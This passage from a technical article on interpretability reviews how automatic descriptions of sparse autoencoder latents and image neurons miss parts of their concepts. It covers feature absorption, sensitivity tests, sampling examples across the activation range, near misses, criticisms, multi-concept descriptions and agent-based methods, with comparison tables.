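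They picked these cases to warn against generalising from good examples, so the results don't show how common such errors are. Many of their tests used single words or short phrases, which could make a latent that depends on context look worse than it would in normal text. They argue that even a few easily found failures should worry anyone who wants to use latents for safety, and a hand-picked sample is enough for that purpose.

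### Latents that skip part of their concept

Gaps like these can result from how sparse autoencoders learn. *A is for Absorption* (2024) studied latents for the first letter of a word and found that a latent for a general property may be inactive on particular words that have the property, because a more specific latent represents that property instead. Researchers call this feature absorption.

Training favors leaving a general latent inactive on some words that fit its description, because the penalty on activations is larger for two active latents than for one. Suppose a word's activations are the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "begins with S" and one for the word itself. The autoencoder could use a separate latent for each direction, with activations of 1 that add up to 2. Or it could learn one latent that points halfway between the two directions, which would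 reproduce the same activations with an activation of only $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The general "begins with S" latent would then be inactive on that word, even though the word begins with S.

*A is for Absorption* (2024) found more absorption in autoencoders that had more latents or activated fewer of them at once. It also found that some letters are split between latents. For L, a classifier did much better with two latents than with only the best one, but for N the second latent made little difference.

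*DECODE* (2026), a study in which people checked automatic descriptions, includes a latent that seemed to respond to all words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", except "state". Another latent responded only to "state". The separate descriptions were accurate, and a participant noticed the gap only by reading the two latents' examples side by side. As with the Arabic-script latent that often misses a common prefix, the first latent's top examples alone would not reveal the gap.

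To find out how common such gaps are, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested latents without using descriptions. For each latent, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 activating passages, ten of them from the top, and had it write ten new texts with the same properties. They defined the latent's sensitivity as the fraction of new texts that activated it.

When the test was applied to an autoencoder with a million latents for the language model Gemma 2 2B, most latents did well. But of the 1,347 whose descriptions scored at least 0.9 on a standard test, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that responded to a fifth or fewer.

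To check whether the new texts were poor examples, the researchers mixed 62 texts that had failed to activate a latent with real activating passages and had people rate them blind. People judged 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the latent's examples, compared with 83% of the real ones.

With only ten texts per latent, chance accounts for some of the 82. A latent that responds to 70% of similar texts would respond to five or fewer out of ten about 15% of the time. It would respond to two or fewer about 0.2% of the time, so chance is a much less likely explanation for the 23.

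These latents were probably easier than most. Tian and colleagues excluded about 79% of the latents they had sampled because they activated too rarely or no longer responded once the passages were shortened. The new texts also resembled examples taken mostly from the top of the activation range, so a latent could pass this test and still fail to activate on less typical members of its concept.

Average sensitivity fell as autoencoders gained latents, but Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions score higher for autoencoders with more latents. These findings can both be true because a more specialized latent is easier to describe from the texts that activate it, and a typical scoring test includes few of the similar texts that fail to activate it.

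### Examples from the whole activation range

The simplest remedy is to also show the describer weaker activations. Paulo and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the 40 examples a language model uses to describe a latent: from the top, at random among activating passages, or evenly from ten levels of activation. For more than 500 latents, they tested each description on 100 passages that activated the latent, ten from each level, and 100 that didn't.

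Descriptions from top examples scored lower on average, in both detection and fuzzing, than descriptions from the other two methods, which scored about the same as each other. The top-example descriptions were more concise and better at rejecting passages that don't activate the latent, but they missed more of the weaker activations. Sampling evenly across activation levels sometimes produced descriptions too broad to be useful.

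This remedy adds almost no cost, since the describer reads the same number of examples. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of describing a million latents at about $200. A compromise is to combine the two kinds of example. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the activation range.

A description with a higher average score isn't always more useful. The table compares two invented descriptions of a unit that responds to 1 text in 1,000.

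| | Narrow description | Broad description |
|---|---|---|
| Activating texts it accepts | 60% | 80% |
| Other texts it wrongly accepts | 0.5% | 2% |
| Accuracy on a balanced test | 80% | 89% |
| Accepted texts that activate the unit | 11% | 4% |

The broad description scores higher on the balanced test and covers more of what the unit does. But it would be wrong more often when predicting which ordinary texts activate the unit, because it adds more false alarms than correct detections. Top examples tend to produce narrow descriptions, which can be an advantage for this purpose.

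Oikarinen and colleagues used their weighted sample of human labels to score descriptions of 100 neurons in each of two image networks. One method chose a single concept to fit the whole activation range, and its descriptions had an average correlation of 0.19 with the neurons' activations. Two methods that use language models and concentrate on the top images averaged 0.12. The researchers think the focus on top images and the less consistent quality of descriptions written by language models both contribute to the difference.

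Even the better figure is low, though mistakes by image labellers may have lowered all the scores. Oikarinen and colleagues also suggest that language-model methods could do better on sparse autoencoder latents, which top examples may describe more fully. But Paulo and colleagues' results suggest that weaker activations matter for latents too.

### Harder comparisons

Texts that activate the unit weakly can help a describer avoid a definition that is too narrow, and texts that don't activate it help avoid one that is too broad. The most useful of these are near misses, which resemble the activating texts but don't activate the unit.

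*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* finds near misses for its detection tests automatically. It uses 50 random passages on which the latent is inactive, plus up to 50 on which the latent is inactive but another latent with a similar direction is active. For the "sta" latent, the near misses would probably include passages with "state". Finding them takes little extra work, because researchers have already recorded the other latents' activations. But this method can find a near miss only if the autoencoder has a latent for it.

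Accuracy on a test set full of near misses is usually lower than accuracy on ordinary text, and it doesn't measure how often near misses occur. A researcher who wants to know how well a description would perform in practice still needs to test it on a large random sample.

*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) tests whether a model predicts a latent's response better when given the images that activate the latent least or when given versions of the top images in which the latent has been made stronger or weaker. The lowest-ranked images are likely to differ from the top ones in many ways. An edited top image is closer to a near miss because more of the image stays the same.

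Another idea comes from research on explaining datasets. In 2016 Kim and colleagues proposed showing people prototypes together with "criticisms", which are cases that the prototypes represent badly. One way to find criticisms is to compare how similar an input $x$ is, on average, to the whole dataset and to the prototypes:

$$g(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k(x, x_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} k(x, z_j)$$

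Here $k$ measures similarity, the $x_i$ are the $n$ inputs in the dataset, and the $z_j$ are the $m$ prototypes. A large positive value means the prototypes underrepresent a common kind of input.

In the example with kinds A and B, suppose the dataset is all the passages that activate the unit and the prototypes are the unit's top 20 examples. Let similarity be 1 between passages of the same kind and 0 otherwise. Then $g$ is −0.95 for an A passage and 0.95 for a B passage, because 95% of the activating passages are B and none of the prototypes are. The first criticism would therefore be a B passage, which the top 20 examples would almost certainly omit.

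Real passages don't fall into such clear groups, and the result would depend on how researchers measure similarity. If much of a unit's weak activation is noise, the criticisms may be noise too. Criticisms drawn only from activating passages also can't reveal a gap such as "state". Researchers need near misses to find that kind of gap.

### Several concepts for one unit

If a unit responds to more than one thing, a longer description should help. Oikarinen and colleagues used an image model in place of human labels to compare methods. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and real activations for neurons in ResNet-50 and in a vision transformer.

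| Description | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, one concept | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Weighted sum, several concepts | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Logical combination (INVERT), one concept | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Logical combination (INVERT), several concepts | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| One combination of three concepts | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Five combinations of three concepts, one for each activation band | 0.15 | 0.06 |

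(The weighted sums here are linear explanations that use the dataset's own labels.)

Extra concepts helped the weighted sums most, perhaps because the weights show how strongly the unit responds to each concept. The sums for ResNet-50 used 4.4 concepts on average, and the sums for the transformer used two. For INVERT, extra concepts helped on one network and hurt on the other.

The last two rows are more surprising, because five separate descriptions, one for each level of activation, used 15 concepts in total but did only slightly better than a single combination of three. Part of the reason may be that both methods used a labelled dataset that lacks many animal species, which are important in networks trained on ImageNet. Both methods are also designed for activations at many positions in an image, which the transformer neurons didn't have. These results are therefore weak evidence against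 describing each level separately, but they show that a longer description isn't necessarily better.

Longer descriptions are also harder to read, and they are more expensive to check because someone has to label every concept. Oikarinen and colleagues spent $0.72 to check one single-concept description with crowd workers. In the later version of their study, *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), they budget about $2.20, with three raters per image instead of two.

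### Agents that run experiments

Unlike these remedies, which all choose evidence before anyone has a hypothesis, an agent can choose evidence to test one. In *SAGE* (2025) and *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), a language model proposes descriptions of a latent, tests them against the latent's actual activations and revises them. If an agent suspected that a latent responds to coffee, it could try "macchiato" and "coffin" to check whether the latent responds to the meaning or the spelling.

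Being able to run experiments doesn't guarantee better descriptions. Oikarinen and colleagues' crowd study included two language-model methods. One was MAIA, an agent that can generate and edit images to test its ideas, and the other follows a fixed series of steps. MAIA's descriptions had an average correlation of 0.12, about the same as the other method's. Running MAIA on 100 neurons cost $65 for ResNet-50 and $116 for the transformer, which is thousands of times as much per unit as Paulo and colleagues' descriptions of latents. An agent may use its experiments for positive tests, which cannot show that "kind A" is too narrow.

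That version of MAIA used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and current agents are much more capable. Tigges and colleagues used agents to write the descriptions that reached 95% accuracy. But that figure alone doesn't show how much the experiments contributed, because a description based only on top examples might also do well against random text.

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses experiments to train a describer instead. The describer receives a latent's direction and proposes several descriptions. Another model writes texts to fit each one, and the researchers train the describer to prefer the descriptions whose texts activate the latent most strongly.

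They compared it with descriptions from Neuronpedia, which are based on a latent's activating examples. The table shows, for two layers of each model, how often texts written from the descriptions activated the latent.

| Model and layer | Neuronpedia with GPT-4o-mini | Neuronpedia with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Trained describer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, first layer tested | 21% | 40% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 9B, second layer tested | 28% | 49% | 55% |
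| Llama 3.1 8B, first layer tested | 34% | 56% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, second layer tested | 28% | 50% | 52% |
| Gemma 2 27B, first layer tested | 38% | 44% | 54% |
| Gemma 2 27B, second layer tested | 16% | 19% | 27% |

The trained describer did best every time, but in the first four rows, most of the improvement over the default descriptions came from having a better model read the examples. On a separate test of how well descriptions capture a latent's inputs, Claude's descriptions beat the trained describer's in one of those rows, 86% to 84%. Using a better model to read the examples can therefore achieve much of what feedback does, at least on smaller models.

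The training also rewards a description for the strongest activation it produces, which favours exaggeration. For one latent, a text written from the default description, which was about web development and programming, produced no activation. The trained describer named a Dart programming library, and a text written from its description reached an activation of 136, above the recorded maximum of 81. This description is much better at identifying what activates the latent most strongly, but it may be too narrow to cover weaker cases.

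The texts that De Schamphelaere and colleagues generated also led to narrow descriptions and failed to activate some latents at all, especially those that depend on a text's layout. The generator failed on 29% of latents related to lists and tables, compared with 0.1% of those related to topics. For layout-dependent latents, a search through ordinary text can find examples that a model trained to produce strong activations misses.
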